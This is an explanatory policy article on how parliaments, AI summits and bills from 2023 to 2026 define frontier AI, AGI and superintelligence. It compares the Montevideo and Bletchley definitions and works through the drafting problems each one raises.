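# How Parliaments and AI Summits Define Frontier AI and Artificial General Intelligence

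## What a legal definition of advanced AI has to do

Frontier AI, general-purpose AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) are names for highly capable kinds of artificial intelligence. Since 2023, parliaments, governments and international summits have used all four terms in declarations, bills and laws, but the definitions vary from text to text. One text on "frontier AI" may cover a handful of products already on sale, while another covers only machines its drafters expected in the future.

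A legal definition of advanced AI determines who has duties under the law. Developers it covers may have to test their models, report accidents to a regulator or stop work altogether.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is what training produces. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Training runs an enormous number of examples through the network and adjusts the connection strengths, called weights or parameters, to reduce its errors. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as these trained parameters plus the architecture, the plan of calculations that turns an input into an output. A model by itself is little more than a large file of numbers, and people cannot chat with it directly.

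To make AI models usable, a developer builds a system, which consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the settings that connect them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other software.

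Sun and colleagues count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters, and as part of the system otherwise. The standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot therefore belong to the system, as does any database the chatbot searches for answers. A small add-on of trained weights, which developers use to adapt a model cheaply, belongs to the model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests could belong to either, depending on whether engineers trained it or wrote it as a list of rules.

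An agent is a system that can take long sequences of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, explains that developers usually build agents by wrapping a model in extra software, known as a scaffold. The scaffold prompts the model to write a plan and then carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. This changes how much the system can do without changing the model's weights.

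European law makes the same distinction between models and systems. Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface, so the rules for both general-purpose models and systems apply to it.

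The distinction between an AI model and the system built on it matters when a regulator has to act. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service came back after OpenAI added some disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model. The remedy reached only the system, although the complaint concerned the model. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because system-level components had drawn the material out. Legislators have had little to build on in making this distinction. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model", across official and academic sources. Most of the official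 definitions derive from the work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which expressly left questions of liability out of its definition.

### How people ordinarily use the four terms

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, while narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The distinction is not firm. The UK government's 2023 paper listed DALL·E 3, which makes images from written descriptions, among its examples of narrow AI, but Bengio and colleagues listed it as general-purpose in 2026.

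Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. Governments used roughly this definition at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where they defined it by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Because the term is relative, there is always a frontier, and the models on it change every few months.

Bengio and colleagues define AGI as hypothetical AI that does at least as well as humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical work. AGI therefore exists only once a machine meets this fixed standard, whereas frontier AI exists by definition. A summit of parliamentarians in Montevideo, Uruguay, in September 2023 nevertheless treated the two as the same, defining both as AI that acts autonomously and solves novel problems with novel strategies. The Federal's *AI in parliaments* put the attendance at 200 parliamentarians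 from 70 countries.

Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has an entry for AGI but none for superintelligence. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have had to write their own definitions, and not all of these definitions require AI to exceed human level.

### The four parts of a definition

A label such as "frontier" has very little legal effect until a drafter defines it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates what a regulation covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when. For advanced AI, it is more useful to separate the thing covered, the test it must meet, when the test applies, and who decides whether it has met the test.

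A legal definition can cover models, systems or developers. The EU AI Act has rules for models and for systems. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill of July 2026, also sorts developers by size. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a "large" developer has gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of qualifying spending. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, and each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below. A developer's size is easy to determine from its accounts, but it is a weaker guide to whether any particular model is dangerous.

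Tests vary more. A drafter can base a test on the amount of computation used to train a model, its performance on chosen tasks, the range of tasks it can handle, or how it compares with people or rival models.

A legal duty can attach at any stage of a model's development and use. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of general data, which takes weeks or months. They then refine it for particular uses, build it into a system, and deploy it, either internally for their own staff and projects or externally for customers and the public. They continue to update it after release. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

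The power to decide what counts as advanced AI, and to change the test later, may lie with the developer, a regulator, a minister, a court or the legislature. Biometric Update reported that a 2025 US bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This requirement guards against an official widening the law alone, but it also keeps an outdated test in force until Congress approves a new one.

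Suppose a parliament passes this invented rule: *No company may release an AI model that can do most office work as well as a trained employee until the safety regulator has approved it.* Each of the rule's four parts has a gap, even though the rule reads clearly enough.

**The thing covered** is a model. Office work requires files, email, a calendar and a browser, none of which a model has on its own. Suppose one company sells access to a model and a second company builds a scaffold around it that lets it run an office. The first company can object that its model does no office work, and the second can object that it has not released a model.

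The test is whether a model can do "most office work as well as a trained employee". Nobody has specified which tasks count, how many make "most", how good the employee is, or how many attempts the model gets. The result also depends on the tools the tester supplies. The UK government warned in its 2023 paper that better prompts, tools and scaffolds can raise a model's abilities at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. A model that fails the test in January could therefore pass it in June with its weights unchanged.

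A legal definition that applies only when a model is released does not cover a model that a company keeps in-house, even if it does the work of a thousand clerks there. And if a developer releases a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download, a regulator cannot later recall the copies.

The regulator gives approval, but the rule doesn't specify **who decides** whether a model needs it. In practice the company would decide, and it has a strong incentive to find that its model falls just short of the definition.

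The parliament could redraft the rule: *A developer must notify the regulator before using, inside the company or outside it, any system that passes the regulator's published office-work test.* This version covers in-house use and lets the regulator, rather than the company, set the test. But it also obliges developers to test every prototype, and it leaves out a firm that trains a powerful model and sells it without building it into a system. The four parts depend on one another, so fixing one often creates a gap in another.

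### Covering too much and covering too little

Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the purpose of the law, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. If the office-work rule is meant to protect jobs, its test is at least relevant. If the rule is meant to prevent disasters, it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, because it restricts a harmless program that is very good at payroll and scheduling but does not cover a model that is expert at designing pathogens and very bad at managing a calendar.

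A definition that covers too much delays launches and makes developers spend money and time on tests and paperwork, and small firms have the least of either to spare. Useful products reach the public late or never, and inspectors spend time on ordinary software such as payroll systems. The stakes are much higher when the penalty is criminal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Researchers need to know before they start work whether such a law prohibits it.

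A definition that is too narrow leaves the public exposed to the risk the law was meant to reduce, and people may be less vigilant than before because they assume somebody is checking. It is also unfair to the developers it covers, who pay for tests that a rival outside the definition can skip. Schuett gives an example from older definitions of AI, which describe machines that succeed in achieving goals. An autonomous car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so these definitions exclude it even though it is the kind of car that needs regulating.

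Schuett argues that a legal definition should avoid both errors and also be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable with the information officials typically have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. In the United States, precision is also a constitutional matter, because the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law fails if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". When Schuett assessed existing definitions of AI against his six requirements, flexibility was the only one they clearly met. He recommended setting a law's scope by naming the risky techniques, uses and capabilities instead of using the word "AI".

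It is hard to make a legal definition of advanced AI both precise and flexible. A numerical threshold is precise but goes out of date, while a phrase such as "the most advanced models" stays current but leaves people arguing about what it covers. Sun and colleagues favour setting the outer boundary in statute and leaving the details to secondary rules, which are easier to amend. That seems the most workable arrangement for such a fast-moving field, though it gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the secondary rules.

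### From declarations to treaties

The more legal force a text has, the more precise it needs to be, because vague wording does little damage in a declaration but a great deal in a criminal statute.

The outcome document, the agreed text of a summit or conference, is at the bottom of the scale. At a conference in Malaysia in November 2025, parliamentarians adopted the Kuala Lumpur Declaration on responsible AI. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2025), the world organisation of national parliaments, it "urged" parliaments to assess their readiness for AI and to review their privacy laws. The declaration contains 13 recommendations, according to a later IPU committee motion (IPU, 2026), and parliaments have no legal duty to follow any of them. Voluntary commitments are promises by companies, like those that leading developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They tend to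 be more specific than declarations, but a company can still withdraw them. A committee report carries the authority of the legislators who took evidence for it, and in some parliaments the government must reply to it, but it creates no duties for developers.

A bill's chance of becoming law depends partly on who introduces it. In Britain, a government bill has ministers and usually a majority behind it, so it is much more likely to pass than a private member's bill, which an individual legislator introduces without that backing. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one such private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, in September 2026 under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence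 ban, No 10 says no*.

The American system does not divide bills this way, because members of Congress introduce all of them, but proposals still move through stages. The Great American AI Act came out in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which ranks below a bill because nobody had formally introduced it, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that framework, is a bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before a House committee.

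A statute binds the people and companies it covers, and courts enforce it. The EU AI Act has this force in every member state. The articles of an EU law are binding, but recitals, such as the AI Act's recital on models and user interfaces, only help courts interpret the articles.

Treaties rank highest because they bind states themselves, but they bind only the states that ratify them, and a treaty usually needs a national statute before it applies to companies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and Parliamentarians for Global Action (2024) described it as the first legally binding global treaty on the subject. A state that has signed the convention but not ratified it has taken a step towards its obligations without yet accepting them.

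### Main texts, September 2023 to late 2026

The IPU's *Extreme risks from AI* gives the dates of the IPU resolutions and the Red Lines call. IPU (2026) gives the date of the UN dialogue, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives the date of the safety report.

- **September 2023:** Montevideo parliamentary summit (outcome document)
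- **November 2023:** Bletchley Declaration (outcome document)
- **March 2024:** European Parliament's adoption of the EU AI Act (statute); IPU resolution on autonomous weapons and AI
- **May 2024:** Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (voluntary commitments)
- **September 2024:** Council of Europe convention on AI, opening for signature (treaty)
- **October 2024:** IPU resolution on AI, democracy, human rights and the rule of law
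- **September 2025:** Global Call for AI Red Lines (public appeal); California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (statute)
- **November 2025:** Kuala Lumpur Declaration (outcome document)
- **February 2026:** *International AI Safety Report 2026* (expert report)
- **June 2026:** Great American AI Act (discussion draft)
- **July 2026:** first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva (intergovernmental meeting); FRONTIER Act (US bill)
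- **September 2026:** Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK private member's bill); Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban (US bill)

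## The parliamentary definition: solving novel problems with novel strategies

The Montevideo summit that equated frontier AI with AGI was the second world meeting of committees of the future. These parliamentary committees study long-term change. Finland created the first one in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. By July 2025, at least 14 similar bodies were operating in Latin America, Europe and Asia, according to *Parliamentary Committees for the Future* (Aceituno, 2025).

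### How the summit arrived at its wording

The Parliament of Uruguay and the IPU jointly ran the summit from 25 to 27 September 2023. The outcome document, IPU's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023), reports that more than 300 people from 70 parliaments attended, including parliamentarians, experts and practitioners. Representatives of leading AI companies also took part.

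The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation with branches in dozens of countries, played a large part in the event. Lydia Garrido, the chair of its Uruguay branch, was the key organiser, according to its *Mini Trip Report* (2023). Participants met in working groups across two workshops to discuss how legislatures could plan for the future, how to regulate frontier AI, and what the summit's declaration should contain. At the closing session, the head of the Slovenian delegation recommended that the declaration call for a UN convention on future AI, and the final text does so.

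Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's chief executive, divided AI into narrow, general and super in the slides for his address, *Anticipatory Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2023). He expected AGI to address novel problems without pre-programming, act autonomously "as if it were a conscious being", and keep rewriting its own code to become more intelligent. He also expected it to make phone calls and interview people. He reported that some experts thought AGI possible in as little as three to five years. National and international rules would take about that long to agree and put into practice, so he urged parliaments to start exploring them at once.

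The key sentence of the outcome document, in its first paragraph, says that AI may eventually "act autonomously to solve novel problems with novel strategies beyond human abilities". It gives two names for this in brackets, "artificial general intelligence or frontier AI". The next sentence says that many experts believed this was possible "within five years", or by September 2028.

Glenn's address probably influenced this wording, since autonomy, novel problems and a similar forecast appear in both. But neither his slides nor the trip report states that the wording came from him, and the match is only partial. The slides never mention novel strategies, and they describe AGI as reasoning "similar to humans", while the summit's text has "beyond human abilities". Glenn also referred to "some AGI experts", where the summit's text has "many experts".

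### Two names for one future technology

The bracketed text describes frontier AI as something still to come. Five weeks later, governments at Bletchley Park used the same term for models at least as capable as the best then on the market. A company could therefore have been selling frontier AI by the Bletchley definition before anyone had built it by the parliamentary one.

The material around the summit already conflated the two labels. Glenn's slides use "AGI companies" for the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that then consisted of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Millennium Project's trip report mentions plans for a "UN Convention on AGI or Frontier AI". The confusion is understandable because the companies with the most capable models were also the ones trying to build AGI, but a company's goal of building AGI is a poor guide to what its current product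 can do.

Paragraph 13 of the outcome document asks parliaments to consider regulations "for both current narrow AI and future forms of Artificial General Intelligence", but the document has no category for a model like GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months before the summit, and it could write software, summarise contracts and answer questions on chemistry. It was not narrow in the ordinary sense, and nobody at the summit suggested that it could outdo humanity with strategies of its own. A parliament that followed the document's division would have had to regulate GPT-4 alongside chess programs or wait to regulate it.

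The sentence was never meant to have legal force. It appears under the heading "Awareness of the current context", and none of the recommendations depends on its exact terms. The word "frontier" occurs only there, and AGI appears again, alone, in paragraph 13.

### The four elements

A legislator looking for a definition of AGI could still easily borrow the sentence, because it is short and published under the IPU's name. Each of its four elements would need a different kind of evidence.

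To decide whether an AI acted autonomously, an investigator would need a record of what people did. Somebody may have chosen the problem, broken it into parts, corrected the system's course or told it when to stop, and the definition doesn't limit any of this. A system could count as autonomous if it works by itself for some hours on a task that a person gave it, as agents routinely do, or only if it also chooses its own goals. In later slides, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, gives four conditions for shutting an AI down, which he attributes to the head of Microsoft AI. Acting autonomously and setting its own goals are separate items on that list. A drafter who wants "autonomously" to include choosing goals would need to say so in the definition.

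A **novel problem** may be new to the machine or new to everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper that scores AI on ten human cognitive abilities, uses the first sense. One of the ten is on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving novel problems "without relying exclusively on previously learned schemas", or ready-made patterns. Testing this requires questions that the developer has kept out of the training data. That is hard to guarantee when developers train on much of the internet, and a question that looks new may be an old one reworded. To show that a problem is new to everyone, an investigator checks the published literature for earlier solutions. The two senses can apply to entirely different problems. A puzzle invented this morning is new to every machine but may still be easy, and a famous unsolved problem may have thousands of pages about it in the training data.

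**Novel strategies** are even harder to establish, because specialists would have to compare the AI's approach with everything people had tried before. Most new proofs, drugs and engineering designs recombine known parts. Experts often disagree about when a recombination counts as a new method, so a regulator would often have no agreed standard to apply.

This element also fits the purpose of safety law badly, since danger seldom depends on originality. The IPU's event on extreme risks from AI named four areas of concern:

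- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to nuclear command and control
- help for non-experts in developing biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democratic processes
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

An AI could do serious damage in any of the first three areas with methods that are already public. For example, a model that guided a novice through a published technique for growing a pathogen would use no novel strategy, so the Montevideo definition would not cover it.

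The last element, **beyond human abilities**, depends on which humans the drafter means. *A Definition of AGI* uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. A parliament could instead choose a trained specialist, the best specialist alive, or a whole research community working for decades, and AI would pass these standards years apart. The comparison also needs rules about time and tools. Without them, a pocket calculator could meet this element because it multiplies faster than any person.

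The grammar also leaves unclear what "beyond human abilities" describes. It might describe the strategies, in which case people must be unable to devise them, or perhaps to carry them out. Or it might describe the whole performance, so that only the result matters. All of these readings set a higher standard than the usual definition of AGI, which requires a machine to do at least as well as people, so the summit used a term for human-level AI to describe something closer to superintelligence.

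The definition does not require breadth, which is odd for a definition of general intelligence. A modern chess program chooses its own moves, faces positions that have never occurred before, finds plans that surprise grandmasters and beats every one of them. On an ordinary reading it meets all four elements, and such programs existed long before 2023. The definition also does not require reliability, so a system that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would qualify.

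### Testing the definition on results from 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

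On the easier readings, this proof meets all four elements. The models found the argument, nobody had solved the problem before, the argument as a whole was new, and people had tried for 35 years without finding a proof.

The answer is different under the demanding readings. Mathematicians posed the conjecture, so the proof is no evidence that the models choose their own goals. The problem was unsolved but familiar, with decades of published work on it. Specialists in the field will have to judge whether the strategy is new in a deeper sense, as a method that opens up other problems, because Lean checks only whether an argument is valid, not whether it is original. No human had solved the problem, but the proof doesn't show that no human could have, and it is hard to think of evidence that would.

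A less celebrated result shows that the word "strategies" can exclude record-setting work. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explained in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). On a strict reading of the definition, they do not count because their strategy was 20 years old.

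ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of interactive puzzle environments whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

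That is good evidence that the AI can solve problems that are new to it, and probably better evidence than the mathematical proof. But people can solve all of the environments too, so even a perfect score would show only that the AI matches human abilities.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% in the standard one, so some of its performance came from the software around the model. A regulator assessing autonomy would have to decide which set-up counts before it could say how much the AI had done by itself.

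A court could not determine from the sentence which reading is right. Under the easier readings, the event that the summit's experts thought possible within five years happened in a little over three, while under the demanding ones, none of these results shows that it has happened.

### How the definition of AGI changed after Montevideo

The Millennium Project continued to use the idea of novel problems but kept changing the wording. Its 2024 background sheet, *AGI Background*, sorts AI into the same three kinds as Glenn's Montevideo slides. Narrow AI is a tool that already exists, AGI will act more like an agent, and superintelligence will set its own goals independently of human control.

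The idea then reached the United Nations through the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), a group of former assembly presidents. At a 2024 meeting in Seoul, the council called for a panel of AGI experts, which Glenn chaired. Its eight other members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national committee of experts on AI governance.

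*Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reproduces the panel's terms of reference, which state that there is "no universally accepted definition of AGI" and then give one that most AGI experts supposedly agree on. The finished report came out in May 2025. A Dutch translation, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, has a different definition in its summary and keeps the one from the terms of reference in an annex. A year later, Glenn briefed the council again and divided AGI into three stages.

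| Date | Text | Novelty | Human standard | Rewriting its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Montevideo outcome document, IPU | Novel problems, novel strategies | Beyond human abilities | Not mentioned |
| 2024 | Background sheet, The Millennium Project | Novel problems, novel solutions | Similar to humans | Included |
| 2024 | UN panel's terms of reference, dw2 | Many novel problems, novel solutions | Similar to or beyond human abilities | Included |
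| May 2025 | Summary of the UN panel's report, UNCPGA | Not mentioned | Matches or exceeds human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks | Not mentioned |
| May 2026 | First stage of AGI, Glenn | Not mentioned | Equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks | Moved to the second stage |

Small changes in the definition's wording have large effects. If abilities "similar to" those of humans are enough, the ARC-AGI-3 score becomes relevant evidence, which it could not be under the Montevideo text. Replacing "strategies" with "solutions" means the elliptic curve records count, because the curves were new even though the technique was not. Requiring "many" novel problems excludes the chess program.

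The panel's report is also internally inconsistent. Its summary defines AGI as matching or exceeding people in "diverse" cognitive tasks, while its introduction uses "most". The English announcement, The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), uses "a broad range of tasks". A model that equals people at translation, programming and chemistry but cannot manage a project for a month might meet the "diverse" definition but not the "most" definition.

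Dropping novelty was an improvement, because testers can compare an AI with people on a list of tasks, but nobody has a reliable measure of originality. However, the panel also dropped autonomy from its main definition, even though its case for urgent action rests on autonomy. According to the UNCPGA report, AGI differs from earlier AI because it could plan and carry out harmful actions without human oversight. A system that matched people at diverse tasks but did nothing until somebody typed a question would be AGI under the summary's definition, yet it would lack the property that most worried the panel.

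Glenn's three stages deal with part of this problem by separating what the earlier definitions had bundled together:

- **Early AGI** does at least as well as people across a varied set of cognitive tasks. Glenn noted that some people think AI has already reached this stage, but he did not name them.
- **Mid AGI** can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly. Glenn thought this could arrive in two to five years and warned that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off.
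- **Later AGI** is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control.

The first stage repeats the definition in the report's summary almost word for word. Rewriting code, which the terms of reference had made part of AGI itself, now belongs to the second stage. A system might therefore count as AGI under the report's summary but not under its annex. The stages are more useful to a legislator than a single threshold because a law could attach different duties to each, as it could with other graded scales of AGI. But a bill that referred only to "AGI" would leave the stage unclear.

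The narrow category also became harder to maintain over the same period. The background sheet classes generative AI, which produces text and images, as narrow AI, and lists the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration as texts that address only narrow AI. But the Bletchley Declaration is about frontier AI, which the Montevideo document had equated with AGI. By June 2025 Glenn had partly recognized a class of models between narrow AI and AGI. A table in his slides for a talk in Turku (Glenn, 2025) describes general-purpose AI as more flexible than narrow AI but "not yet AGI". That describes a chatbot better than either of the Montevideo categories does, although the table still places general-purpose AI in the narrow column.

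### Later parliamentary texts

Later parliamentary documents did not reuse the definition. The four main texts use neither "AGI" nor "frontier AI", and none gives a reason.

IPU members unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in Geneva in October 2024, just over a year after Montevideo. IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024) refers throughout to "AI", "AI systems" or "AI technologies", and once to "generative AI". Its 25 recommendations concern present harms such as disinformation, deepfake pornography, biased training data and job losses, along with the gap between rich and poor countries. Rempel Garner and Lugangira (2024), the two legislators who prepared it, started from ChatGPT, writing in *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* that with its launch in 2022 "the world crossed a new frontier in technological advancement". They used "frontier" in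 its everyday sense, for a line already crossed, whereas the Montevideo document had used the word for something still to come.

The clearest break came at the next summit in the series, held in Santiago, Chile, in January 2025. IPU's *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (2025) lists AI alongside nanotechnology, genetic modification and quantum computing. It calls on parliaments to provide a legal framework for "fast-evolving technologies, such as artificial intelligence", and it welcomes the IPU's 2024 resolution but does not mention the Montevideo document. This time the 17 delegations also discussed ocean pollution, outer space and digitalisation, according to Aceituno.

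The conference in Malaysia that November drew parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries. IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) is more anxious in tone than the Santiago text and calls for agreement on "red lines", but it does not specify the lines or the kinds of AI they would apply to. An IPU committee followed up in Istanbul in April 2026 with a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), which reports that more than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI. Like the declaration, the motion treats AI as a single subject.

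This has advantages. A rule against deepfake pornography should apply to any model that can make it, whether or not anyone has settled what AGI is. The disadvantage is that these texts don't single out the most capable systems, so their advice on AI literacy and national readiness applies equally to a translation tool and to a model that could attack a power grid.

Some of the IPU's other work sorts AI by the harm it might do. The IPU's 2025 conference report, *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*, calls for "decisive regulation" of high-risk AI, meaning systems that clearly threaten democratic integrity, public safety or human rights. By November 2026 the IPU had also published an issue brief on the role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks from AI. Categories like these avoid the argument about novelty, and they would cover the model that teaches a novice to grow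 a pathogen. But they require a regulator to predict what harm a general-purpose model might do before knowing how people will use it.

Participants at Montevideo wanted the committees of the future to meet at least once a year. Chile offered to host the next summit in 2024, but it took place in January 2025. The Santiago document invited Kenya and Morocco to submit proposals for a fourth summit, and Aceituno reported that Uganda was also interested. The fourth summit does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026.

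## The summit definition: matching today's most advanced models

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 took their definition of frontier AI almost word for word from the UK government, which hosted the summit and had to tell its guests which kinds of AI they would discuss.

### The UK definition and the Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, a scope paper from the weeks before the event, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials based this definition on ones that companies and civil society groups were already using. The government repeated it in its October discussion paper and gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. It added that frontier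 AI might one day use a different technology.

The definition could be loose because it only had to set an agenda, and no company's duties depended on it. About 100 people were to spend two days discussing two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and to national policy. Officials were still working out exactly where the frontier was, according to the scope paper.

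At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which New Zealand joined in October 2024. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies in response, and support a research network on frontier AI safety (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They also agreed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but set no penalty for neglecting it.

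The Declaration expands the host's definition to include "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The scope paper had treated narrow AI as a separate subject for the summit, alongside frontier AI. The UK government wanted narrow AI on the agenda because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and because a general-purpose model might use a narrow one as a tool.

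The addition sets a stricter test for narrow models. A highly capable general-purpose model qualifies if it matches today's most advanced models, even if it is harmless. A narrow model must also be able to cause harm, so the definition excludes a champion chess program but could include a model that designs toxic proteins.

The grammar is also awkward, because the requirement to match the most advanced models seems to apply to both general-purpose and narrow AI. No protein model can match a chatbot's range, so it makes sense to compare them only in the protein model's field. But then a narrow tool would drop out of the frontier as soon as general-purpose models overtook it in its field, even if it could still help a poisoner.

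### Fixed and moving readings of "today"

In a dated document, "today" most naturally means the document's date, which would make the best models of November 2023 the permanent standard. It could also mean the day someone applies the definition, in which case the standard rises with every important release.

The wording gives some support to both a fixed line and a moving one. "Exceed" makes most sense if the line is fixed, because every better model released later would then count. If the line moves, hardly any model can exceed the best of its own day. But a frontier usually moves, and the UK scope paper predicted that this one would advance.

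On the fixed reading, almost every general-purpose model now on sale is frontier AI. The definition also covers models from smaller and smaller companies, because training keeps getting cheaper. The UK government's discussion paper put the cost of developing the most capable models of 2023 at tens of millions of pounds, and it cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the computation needed to reach the same performance each year. At that rate, matching a leading 2023 model would take about an eighth of the computation by late 2026.

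If "today" means whenever the definition is applied, the definition covers only the leading models at that time. How many models that includes depends on how close a model must come to "match" the most advanced ones, which the definition leaves open.

Leading models also have different strengths. If one is best at programming and another at biology, a definition that required a match on every capability could exclude both. If a match on a single capability were enough, a mediocre model with excellent Japanese would qualify. A regulator would therefore need some overall ranking and a margin for models that fall just short.

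Given such a ranking, a moving frontier always has members, whereas the Montevideo category may be empty. This affects the kind of law each definition can support. A duty to report to a regulator suits a moving frontier, because there is always a company to do the reporting. A ban does not suit it, because if a government removed the models at the frontier, the next best would become the most advanced and the ban would apply to those, and so on.

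A definition tied to the most advanced models also sets no threshold for danger. The leading models would be frontier AI even if they were all harmless, while if 50 models could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, only the top few would count. A model can also stop qualifying when a competitor releases a better one, even if its own weights haven't changed.

The fixed reading does set a level, but an imprecise one. The UK discussion paper warned that models could be more capable than tests indicated, because researchers and users often found abilities that pre-release testing had missed. There is also no particular reason to think that models became dangerous in November 2023, which was simply when the summit took place.

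### Applying the definition to three models

Suppose a regulator applies the definition to three models in December 2026. The first is GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The second is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that is a few months behind the most advanced models. The third is GPT-4, which was at the frontier when delegates met at Bletchley. According to the UK government's discussion paper, GPT-4 scored around the median human level on calculus questions, and the AI agents of that time often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step.

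The regulator could compare each model with the best models of 2023 or the best of today. It could also permanently fix a model's status on the day of its release, which would at least keep developers' duties from changing whenever a rival launched a new model.

| Model | Compared with the best of November 2023 | Compared with the best of December 2026 | Compared with the best at its own release |
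|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |
| Open-weight model a few months behind | Frontier | Not frontier, unless "match" allows for the lag | Not frontier, unless "match" allows for the lag |
| GPT-4 | Frontier | Not frontier | Frontier |

Astra is at the frontier whichever comparison the regulator chooses. Judging models at release gives the strangest result, because the regulator keeps supervising GPT-4 but does not supervise a far more capable open-weight model.

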